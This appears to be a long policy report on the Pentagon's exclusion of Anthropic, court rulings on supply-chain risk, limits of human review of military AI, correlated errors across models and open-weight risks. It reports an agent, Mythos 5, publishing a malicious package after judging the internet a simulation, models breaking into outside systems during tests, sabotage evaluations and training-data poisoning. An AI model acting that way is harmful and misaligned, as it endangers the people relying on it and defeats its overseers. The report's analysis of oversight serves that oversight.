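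Anthropic also argued that the department had ignored less drastic options. The majority thought Hegseth could cut ties completely rather than undertake a slow and uncertain inquiry into every prime contractor's use of Claude. It also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless. The department had sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and declined to reverse its decision on June 3. Lin had found the lack of advance notice unconstitutional for the other designation, partly because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access before the damage was done.

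The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two statutes. They conflict over why the department acted. The majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin found that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason.

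Michael's memo gives some support to both findings, because he wrote that the risk rose first with Anthropic's contract terms and later with its statements to the press. Lin's account fits the memo better, since Michael complained specifically about Anthropic airing this dispute in public, which is different from supporting regulation. She also had more evidence, because she was reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's February 27 posts, which attacked the company's ideology at length.

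The majority was reviewing a prediction by the defense secretary, to which it gave extra deference because national security was involved. It did not find that Claude is unsafe, so its conclusion that the department had "ample support" is weak evidence of how a future version of Claude would behave.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

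The wording also supports her reading. Congress wrote "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and "maliciously" would add almost nothing if any skilful control of a product counted as manipulation, because the law would then already cover introducing an unwanted function without malice. The majority's best textual point is that Congress could have copied the 2010 wording but chose broader terms, including "any person" and "manipulate". That shows Congress wanted to cover more than section 3252 does, but covering hostile acts by people who aren't foreign adversaries would already be a large extension.

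*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to different threats. Judges routinely use dictionaries, but a dictionary lists a word's possible meanings, and judges still have to choose among them.

Henderson also wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Such a restriction may be set by contract and leave no trace in the model's weights, so if she is right about what the majority held, the ruling covers much more than training.

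### What the ruling means for other developers

The two courts ruled on one company's conduct. The table below extrapolates from their reasoning to suggest how each reading would treat other ways a model might fail the military.

| What might go wrong | Section 3252, as Lin read it | 2018 law, as the majority read it | 2018 law, as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer secretly trains the model to fail at certain missions | Covered, given some basis for suspecting it | Covered | Covered |
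| A hostile outsider poisons the training data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The developer openly trains the model to refuse some lawful requests | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The developer enforces a usage limit in a contract | Not covered | Covered, according to Henderson | Not covered |
| The model behaves recklessly although nobody intended it | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered |

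The majority's reading reaches furthest when it is applied to open refusals, because all the department's suppliers train their models to refuse some things. OpenAI says it keeps power over the safety software around its classified deployment, and that power fits the words "control" and "decline to allow" at least as well as anything Anthropic does to Claude Gov. OpenAI's contract also restricts some surveillance that current law permits, and a later defense secretary might consider that restriction unreasonable.

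Other developers still have some protection, because meeting the definition isn't enough for an exclusion. The secretary must also decide that the risk to national security justifies excluding the developer and that less intrusive measures wouldn't be enough. But the courts defer heavily to that decision. Under the majority's reading, nearly every frontier developer probably meets the definition, and whether the department excludes a developer depends mostly on what the secretary thinks of that developer.

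Anthropic's competitors have reason to worry about its designation as a supply-chain risk. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, and only one supporting the government, from Thayer.

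Under the majority's reading, it is doubtful that mistakes count as a supply-chain risk, because its definition of "manipulate" seems to require that somebody arranged the result. Nobody at Anthropic arranged for Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package. A government lawyer could argue that the company arranged the training and that motive doesn't matter, but producing a behaviour by accident is different from producing it with good intentions. So the law may be weakest against unintended misalignment, for which there is much better evidence than for sabotage by a developer.

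### Can trust tell suppliers apart?

If critics object that the department's reasoning applies to every developer, its natural answer is that it trusts the others because they accepted the any-lawful-use term. A company that has agreed to all lawful uses has no declared reason to train its model against one of them. If its model refuses a lawful order, both sides can treat the refusal as a fault and try to fix it. With Anthropic, the department might first have to argue about whether the refusal was a fault.

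The government undermined this sensible distinction in court. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, which implied that Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing. Lin took this as a concession. If a signature can't make Anthropic trustworthy, the department needs some other reason to rely on one from OpenAI or Google. Michael's email of March 4 makes the government's position even stranger, because he was hoping for a signature from the company he had just described as hostile.

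Choosing a trusted supplier also addresses only part of the risk. In an invented example, two suppliers' models each fail 20 of 10,000 lawful military requests for reasons nobody intended. The distrusted supplier's model also refuses 5 by design, and the trusted supplier's refuses 1. Switching to the trusted supplier reduces the failures from 25 to 21. But if the trusted supplier's model had 30 unintended failures instead of 20, switching would raise the total to 31. The department can't tell whether switching reduces or increases failures unless it measures the unintended ones, and a company's willingness to sign a contract is weak evidence of how often those occur.

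Deliberate refusals might do more damage than these totals indicate, because they would cluster in the missions that the developer objects to. Four extra refusals would hardly matter if they were spread over routine paperwork, but they could matter if they all came in the same operation. This is a fair reason to give intent more weight than the number of deliberate refusals implies, though it would more easily justify keeping a supplier away from the missions it objects to than banning it everywhere.

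The exclusion might also make other developers less candid, if they conclude that volunteering their models' weaknesses could start a similar dispute. Amodei told the department about his models' failure modes while explaining why he wanted limits on their use, and a buyer that can't inspect the weights needs this kind of information. Developers could avoid a dispute by disclosing a weakness and accepting the contract term anyway, and the majority said that refusing the term led to the exclusion. But a company that thinks its model is unsafe for a task may not want to sign a contract that allows that use.

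The courts might also have to decide whether training is a form of speech. In a brief filed with several other organisations, the free-speech group FIRE (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Lin did not need to decide this, because she based her ruling on Anthropic's public statements. If FIRE is right, the government would have trouble punishing a company for the values it trains into a model, but could presumably still decline to buy the model.

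### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. That is a small sample, and courts grant few such petitions, so the outcome is hard to predict.

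Lin's ruling may not be final either. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). An earlier appeal, against the temporary injunction Lin issued in March, had been on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic's win in California does not restore its access to military work, because the separate exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect. Contractors have to plan around that exclusion while the appeals continue. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Some may stop even for non-military work, which no law requires but which would give Hegseth part of what he demanded on February 27.

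## Human judgment at the point of use

After dropping Anthropic, the Defense Department still relies on other companies' models, which it can't see inside either. A common answer is that the model only advises and a person decides, so if something went wrong in the model's training, the analyst or commander using it should notice before anyone acts on the result. The department's directive on human judgment covers weapons, but not most of the military's work with language models.

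### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the latest public version took effect on January 25, 2023.

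Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, point out and prioritize targets, as long as the operator makes the selection.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the first three. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do certain defensive systems supervised by an operator, such as those that protect a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of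 waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA. Congress has since passed a provision on waiver notification, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though it is often thought to. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't either. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is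 reasonable, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but the vagueness also weakens the autonomous-weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, which relies on department policy.

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary until September 3 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would protect troops if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules. No revised directive appears to be public.

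### Which uses of language models it covers

| Use | Does the directive apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself | Yes, usually with senior review | It is an autonomous weapon |
| A model inside a weapon that ranks targets for the operator | Yes, without senior review | The weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the targets |
| Separate planning software that ranks targets | Unclear | It may or may not count as part of a weapon system |
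| Hacking an enemy network | No | The directive exempts cyberspace capabilities |
| Summaries, plans, paperwork and most code | No | The directive exempts systems that aren't weapon systems |

The exemption for cyberspace is awkward, because the best-documented cases of unintended misalignment in commercial models happened during hacking exercises.

Some of the directive's rules for weapons would also be useful for other military AI. If the algorithms in an approved autonomous weapon change so much that they fall outside the original approval, the weapon needs a new senior review. A commercial model that the department replaces every few months could easily change that much. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree appropriate to the danger. A developer that keeps its training data secret and doesn't fully understand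 its own model would struggle to meet this standard.

### Why a person might be enough

The White House memorandum distinguishes controllability, the ability to monitor and correct what a system does, from steerability, the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. The developer of a commercial model does most of the steering. The department can gain some controllability by having a person review the model's outputs, which doesn't require access to the weights or training records.

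That is the main attraction of human control as an answer to vendor-side risk. An officer who notices that a proposed target is a hospital can reject it without knowing whether the mistake came from a backdoor, a badly designed reward or chance. But the argument needs four premises:

1. The person sees the output that would reveal the fault.
2. The person can recognise the fault.
3. The person has the time and authority to act on it.
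4. The person's mistakes are independent of the model's.

If all four premises hold, review is very effective. For example, if a model gets 5 percent of its answers wrong and the reviewer misses 10 percent of those errors, only 0.5 percent of all answers would be errors that get past review. Each premise holds for some military uses and fails for others.

### What the analyst never sees

The first premise is weakest when a model decides what a person reads. Suppose a model goes through 20,000 intelligence reports overnight and picks 200 for an analyst. It makes 50 errors. Thirty are visible in the selection, such as a wrong date or an irrelevant report marked as urgent. The other 20 are important reports it left out.

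An analyst who catches 90 percent of the 30 visible errors finds 27 of the 50 total, or 54 percent. More training and time could raise this to 30 but no higher, because the other 20 errors aren't in anything the analyst reads. If the department measured only how well its analysts check what they are given, it would record a 90 percent success rate and miss almost half of the errors.

The analyst could check a random sample of the 19,800 reports that the model rejected, but finding an omission would probably take a lot of reading, because only 20 of those reports are omissions. In a sample of 200, the expected number of omissions is 200 × 20 / 19,800, or about 0.2, and the chance of finding even one is roughly 18 percent. To have a 95 percent chance, the analyst would have to read about 2,750 rejected reports, nearly 14 times the size of the original selection.

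An independent search can do much better. Suppose a colleague who hasn't seen the model's selection runs an ordinary keyword search that turns up 200 more reports, including 10 of the 20 omissions. The same analyst would find 9 of those 10, for a total of 36 out of 50, which is more than a perfect reading of the original selection would find. But the second search doubles the work and depends on the colleague thinking of the right words.

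Random checks are still worth doing because their results can be pooled. Two hundred checks a day for 100 days would turn up about 20 omissions, enough to notice if many of them concerned the same country or contradicted the same assumption. Pooling is especially useful for faults that come from development, because a slant in the weights affects every desk that uses the model, while one analyst's carelessness affects only one desk. Two analysts who compared notes would be unlikely to notice the slant, since their selections would look plausible and agree with each other.

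### Faults in plain sight

With computer code, a reviewer can usually see everything the model wrote, so the first premise is easier to meet. The second is harder. For example, a program might check whether a user is allowed to open a file and then open it. Both steps look correct, but if an intruder swaps the file in the instant between them, the program opens something the user had no right to read. A reviewer may well approve this code after reading every line, and ordinary tests will pass because nobody swaps the file during a test.

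In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That assistant is long obsolete and current models write far better code, but this may not help reviewers much, since the remaining flaws will tend to be subtle.

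The department has begun to set rules for this work. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8. Code is also the easiest of the four hard cases to protect without relying on a reader's attention. Automated scanners look for known kinds of flaw, including the file-swapping one, and aren't affected by fatigue or deference to the author, but nothing comparable exists for an intelligence summary.

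### Time and authority

The third premise is least likely to hold when the output is a ranked list of targets. Cameron Stanley gave a pace of 2,000 targets in 96 hours for the Maven Smart System in Iran. At that pace, a single officer approving targets around the clock would have had just under three minutes for each, while twenty officers on 12-hour shifts would have had almost half an hour. The number of people who reviewed these targets isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer. At a hearing in Washington on September 16, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

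The order of the list also matters. If officers have time to review only the first 300 of 2,000 suggestions, they won't see a threat that the model ranks 1,400th, even though it is on the list.

A commander's judgment can also be out of date by the time a weapon acts on it. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks based on the commander's original decision, which was to attack the formation.

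Authority is harder to measure than time. An officer may be able to reject a target but be under pressure from a superior to finish the morning's list. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written explanation and approving it doesn't, the department has made approval easier, whatever the officer's formal powers.

Agents add to these problems because they take many steps. If a task has 200 steps and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes 100 minutes, mostly for steps like opening a folder. People would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Approving only the important steps is more practical, but someone has to decide in advance which those are. An approver might not have objected to Mythos 5 opening a free email account, one of its steps towards publishing a malicious package.

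The directive has a good rule for weapons, which could be adapted to agents. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, it has to stop or get more input from an operator. For an agent, software outside the model should enforce such limits, for example by blocking any attempt to publish code until a person approves it. An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval might not ask, because it can misjudge its situation. Mythos 5, for example, had persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation.

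### Do people err independently of the model?

Psychologists have studied the fourth premise more than the others. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and it means that the model's error rate can't simply be multiplied by the reviewer's. Suppose a model identifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, and judges each vehicle independently, would let 5 of the 50 errors through. If a reviewer with the same eyesight and training simply accepts the model's answer in half of those 50 cases, 25 errors get through that way, plus two or three from the rest, for a total more than five times as high.

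*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment in a national-security setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described.

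The study's participants were members of the public, not soldiers, so it is a better guide to the pattern than to how strong it would be in a military headquarters. The pattern is still worrying for the department, because an introductory course on a new chatbot could move staff from distrust into the most vulnerable part of the curve.

Other experiments give an idea of how large the effect can be:

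- In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Without a computer aid, participants responded correctly to 97 percent of certain events. Those with an aid that failed to mention the same events responded to 59 percent, though the information was on their other instruments.
- Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked more than 500 people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50.
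- Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in AI. Those who saw advice from ChatGPT-4o with errors planted in half of the cases scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for doctors who saw advice without planted errors.

The first result is probably the most relevant to intelligence work. People stopped looking for problems that the aid didn't mention, even when they could see the evidence. An analyst may not even have that evidence if the model leaves out a report. The robot experiment is the most dramatic, but its participants were students and online volunteers looking at briefly shown, ambiguous images with no lives at stake. Trained officers might be more stubborn. The doctors, however, were professionals working in their own field, and some training in AI did not protect them.

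In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), Benton and colleagues at Anthropic instructed models to steer people towards bad business decisions. The more forceful versions changed more decisions but also aroused much more suspicion. This offers some reassurance that people can notice crude sabotage, but less that they would notice an unintended fault, which need not look like persuasion.

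There seem to be few published experiments in which serving officers take advice from a current frontier model. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts for a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, but they compared the experts' decisions with those of language models and did not measure how a model's advice changed those decisions. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices overall but differed significantly in their individual actions. The department could measure the effect of such advice with its own staff, tasks and models more easily than almost anyone else.

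### What think tanks propose

National-security think tanks have written a good deal about human control since 2025, but they have focused mostly on definitions, training and responsibility, and much less on faults that begin at the developer. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked commanders to limit what a decision-support system is used for and to train operators in its weaknesses. Both measures help with the second and third premises, but neither would reveal an omission caused by model training that the operators know nothing about.

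CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June memorandum, goes further and argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would settle the unclear row in the table above. Under the current directive, targeting software would then also need realistic testing, legal review and retesting after changes, which could catch some faults before any officer sees the output.

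However, if an operator still selected each target, the software would be semi-autonomous and wouldn't need approval from the three senior officials. The directive wouldn't cover summaries and plans at all, though they influence which targets anyone considers. A paper from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, argues more generally that the directive is necessary but too limited in scope and depth for current AI.

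In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) draws on his own experience to argue for human judgment. He was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009 when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, because he thinks it can calculate probabilities but can't judge intent or context. He is writing about autonomous weapons and doesn't address how a developer trains a model. But his own example should worry anyone who relies on human review, because he had several sources and an experienced team and still saw nothing to suggest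 that he was wrong.

### What approval still achieves

Human approval still limits the harm from any one failure, even when the person misses the first few errors. Suppose a model begins to misidentify ambulances as missile launchers. If it acts alone, it could repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone reads the reports. If a person has to approve each strike, that person can stop after the first few, once news of the mistake arrives. Approval works best against faults that have visible effects soon after they happen, and worst against a gradual bias in what analysts read.

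Human approval also makes someone responsible for the decision. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A model can't take responsibility in a way that matters to a court martial or a grieving family, and an officer who expects to answer for a decision has a strong reason to question it. The White House memorandum likewise keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties when their organisations use AI.

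Blame for an error can fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An officer who has three minutes per target and can't see what the model left out could easily be blamed for an error they did little to cause. The people who accepted the model and set the pace of work should share the responsibility, because they could have changed the conditions that made the error hard to catch.

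The department can strengthen each premise, which is the best reply to the critics. Officers could record their own judgment before seeing the model's, which makes it harder for the model's answer to shape theirs. Analysts could keep at least one source that never passes through the model. The department could also plant known errors among the outputs and count how many its reviewers catch, which would replace the assumed 90 percent catch rate in the example of the 200 reports with a measured one. Airport security already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

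All of these measures take time, which the department hopes to save by using AI. It would make sense to concentrate them where an error could kill someone or go undiscovered for months, and to skip them for routine paperwork such as travel forms. So far there is little sign of a plan. The department's 2021 principles for responsible AI call for real-time monitoring, but Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review of ten military AI projects, told NPR that the principles are only a memo (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Six of the ten officials in that review said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

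Independent searches are the most expensive of these checks if people do all the searching. A second model could search the rejected reports for a fraction of the cost, and would help to the extent that it doesn't leave out the same reports as the first.

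## Several suppliers, open weights and government-owned models

The Defense Department now buys models from several developers, so it could have one developer's model check another's, but it had other reasons for using several suppliers. On May 1, 2026, when the department announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He says in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that the eight include makers of closed models, makers of open ones and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft. Some of the companies had not yet finalized their contracts, and the department didn't say when their models would be available.

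In September Michael said it was a mistake to rely on only one model, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. Vincent reported that Michael asked what would have happened if the department had picked a model that then fell behind, since the leading model changes "every month", perhaps every week.

Having several suppliers also gives the department more bargaining power. Warren objected that the department seemed to be using its talks with other companies to press Anthropic to drop its limits. A buyer can use the same power to demand training records or advance notice of updates, but the published terms don't show whether the department has done so.

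### The move off Claude

The effort to replace Claude showed that changing suppliers can take months. On February 27 Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). In mid-March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran campaign (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

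The six months ran out at the end of August. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. It is unclear whether he was counting systems, users or prompts. He also said that all the work on the Maven Smart System and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago".

The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The move therefore seems complete, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order. It may not cover the National Security Agency, which was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

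Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had pushed for the change, so he isn't a neutral judge. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, which had no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The remark is therefore weak evidence about which model is better. No comparison of Claude's accuracy with that of its replacements appears to be public.

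The department needed seven months to replace Claude Gov, even though other suppliers were willing and the defense secretary was demanding speed. It could wait that long because Claude Gov was a static copy that Anthropic couldn't switch off. If a developer runs the service itself and withdraws it, a second supplier can fill the gap only if its model is already installed, tested and connected to the same databases. Keeping a spare model ready means testing every important use twice, with a staff that is already too small.

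### Which faults a second supplier removes

Changing suppliers works against problems specific to one company, such as a usage policy, a withdrawal or a bad new version. Comparing several suppliers' models can also expose a guardrail that one developer has secretly trained into its model. If three companies' models get the same request and only one refuses or leaves something out, an analyst has a reason to investigate. Using several suppliers is therefore a fairly good defence against the sabotage that the department feared from Anthropic, and it would have worked with Claude included. It works less well in the middle of an operation, when nobody has time to compare answers.

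Other faults can appear in every supplier's model at once. Developers collect much of the same web text and train on it in similar ways, so a document that an attacker plants online could end up in the training data of several models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, which suggests that recklessness isn't limited to one company's models.

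The most useful recent measurement for the department comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The researchers asked models to choose the better of two responses when the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56; it would be 0 if the errors were independent.

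This makes a second model a much weaker check. If two models each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

With e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, that comes to about 4.8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for independent errors. The table below applies this to 1,000 decisions, of which the first model gets 80 wrong. The last row uses the same method, with an accuracy of 66 percent for the small open models in the study and a correlation of 0.07 between them and the frontier models.

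| Second model | Errors it disputes, out of 80 | Correct decisions it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| Another company's frontier model | 32 | 32 |
| A small open model | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches more of the errors than the frontier model, even though it is much worse at the task. But a person would have to settle 348 disputes to find those 44 errors. The open models a military would want to use are larger and more accurate than these, and may share more of the frontier models' mistakes.

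Buying from different companies made surprisingly little difference. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between versions of Gemini. They could not identify the cause, but adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the result on their main set of questions.

Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

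The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.285 among seven models. Those seven count as about 2.6 independent models under the same correction that applies to near-identical test prompts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those models are old, and some of the correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

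Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of its test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help with such problems. The 17 problems are 5.2 percent of the total (margin of error from 3 to 8 percent), about two and a half times the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Pairwise figures like those in the table may therefore be too optimistic for a larger group.

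These experiments measured ordinary errors on questions with known answers, not misalignment, and none of the tasks was military. The department could get better figures fairly cheaply by giving the same intelligence reports to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, having analysts mark what each model left out, and counting the omissions they share. Until then, using disagreement between models to prompt human review would be safer than treating agreement as confirmation.

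### Weights the government can keep

Anyone can download an open-weight model. Once the department has the file, nobody can withdraw the model, replace it overnight or put a new filter in front of it, and the developer can't see what the military asks it. The file also gives the department most of what it would have gained from Anthropic's weights, which Anthropic declined to share.

Two of the eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, Nvidia and Reflection, are there mainly for their open models. Nvidia makes the Nemotron family, and in June Palantir began offering software that lets agencies run and control Nemotron models in their own secure environments (Edwards (2026), in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). Reflection released its first model, Beam, on October 5, five months after the department announced its agreement.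 Warren had asked Hegseth what criteria the company had met. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that its developer replaced in August (Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). OpenAI, Google and Meta also offer open models. It is unclear which of these models the military runs.

Open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap is wider in hacking, at six to seven months in October according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a hacking gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

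The best open models are Chinese, but the department has promised its troops an "American technology stack". Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. A buyer limited to American open models would therefore be about six months behind. If the department also spent 90 days testing Ergo, its users would be almost nine months behind, far longer than Hegseth's target of 30 days after release. That delay would hardly matter for sorting mail or filling out travel forms. Benchmark scores may also overstate some models' abilities, because developers can train towards well-known tests.

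The department can hold a model's weights without knowing how the developer trained it. If a model has 100 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, it read 150 tokens for every weight, so the file can't contain a full copy of that text. The file also has no record of which answers the developer rewarded, or of a mistake like Google's misplaced penalty. Someone who studies the weights may find a suspicious behaviour without knowing where it came from.

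Developers could publish this information along with the weights, but they seldom do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that full disclosure is possible by releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model it trained on public supercomputers. That model isn't at the frontier, however, and a company with competitors has less reason to disclose as much.

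Open weights also create a security risk. Reflection argues that open systems are safer because more researchers can find their flaws, which is true of the version they can download. But an enemy can download it too, and can try millions of prompts in private until one tricks the model. If the department runs the same weights, that prompt will probably work on its copy. Retraining the copy may or may not stop the attack.

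Retraining also moves some of the risk to the buyer. The department could remove a model's refusals itself, without negotiating with OpenAI or any other supplier. But if the retraining made the model reckless, no supplier would be to blame or obliged to fix it. The department would need people who could recognise the problem, and it has had trouble hiring enough of them to oversee the models it buys.

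### Systems built for the military

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker went further in *Mind the Gap* (October 2024), arguing that military AI may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models. They thought the policy debate had concentrated on whether AI might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected its existing military uses in intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. Commercial models learn from personal data, and nobody has a reliable way to stop that data from contributing to surveillance or targeting, including by an enemy with access to the same models. Putting such a model inside a military system also exposes the system to attacks on the model, such as the poisoning of web text it trains on.

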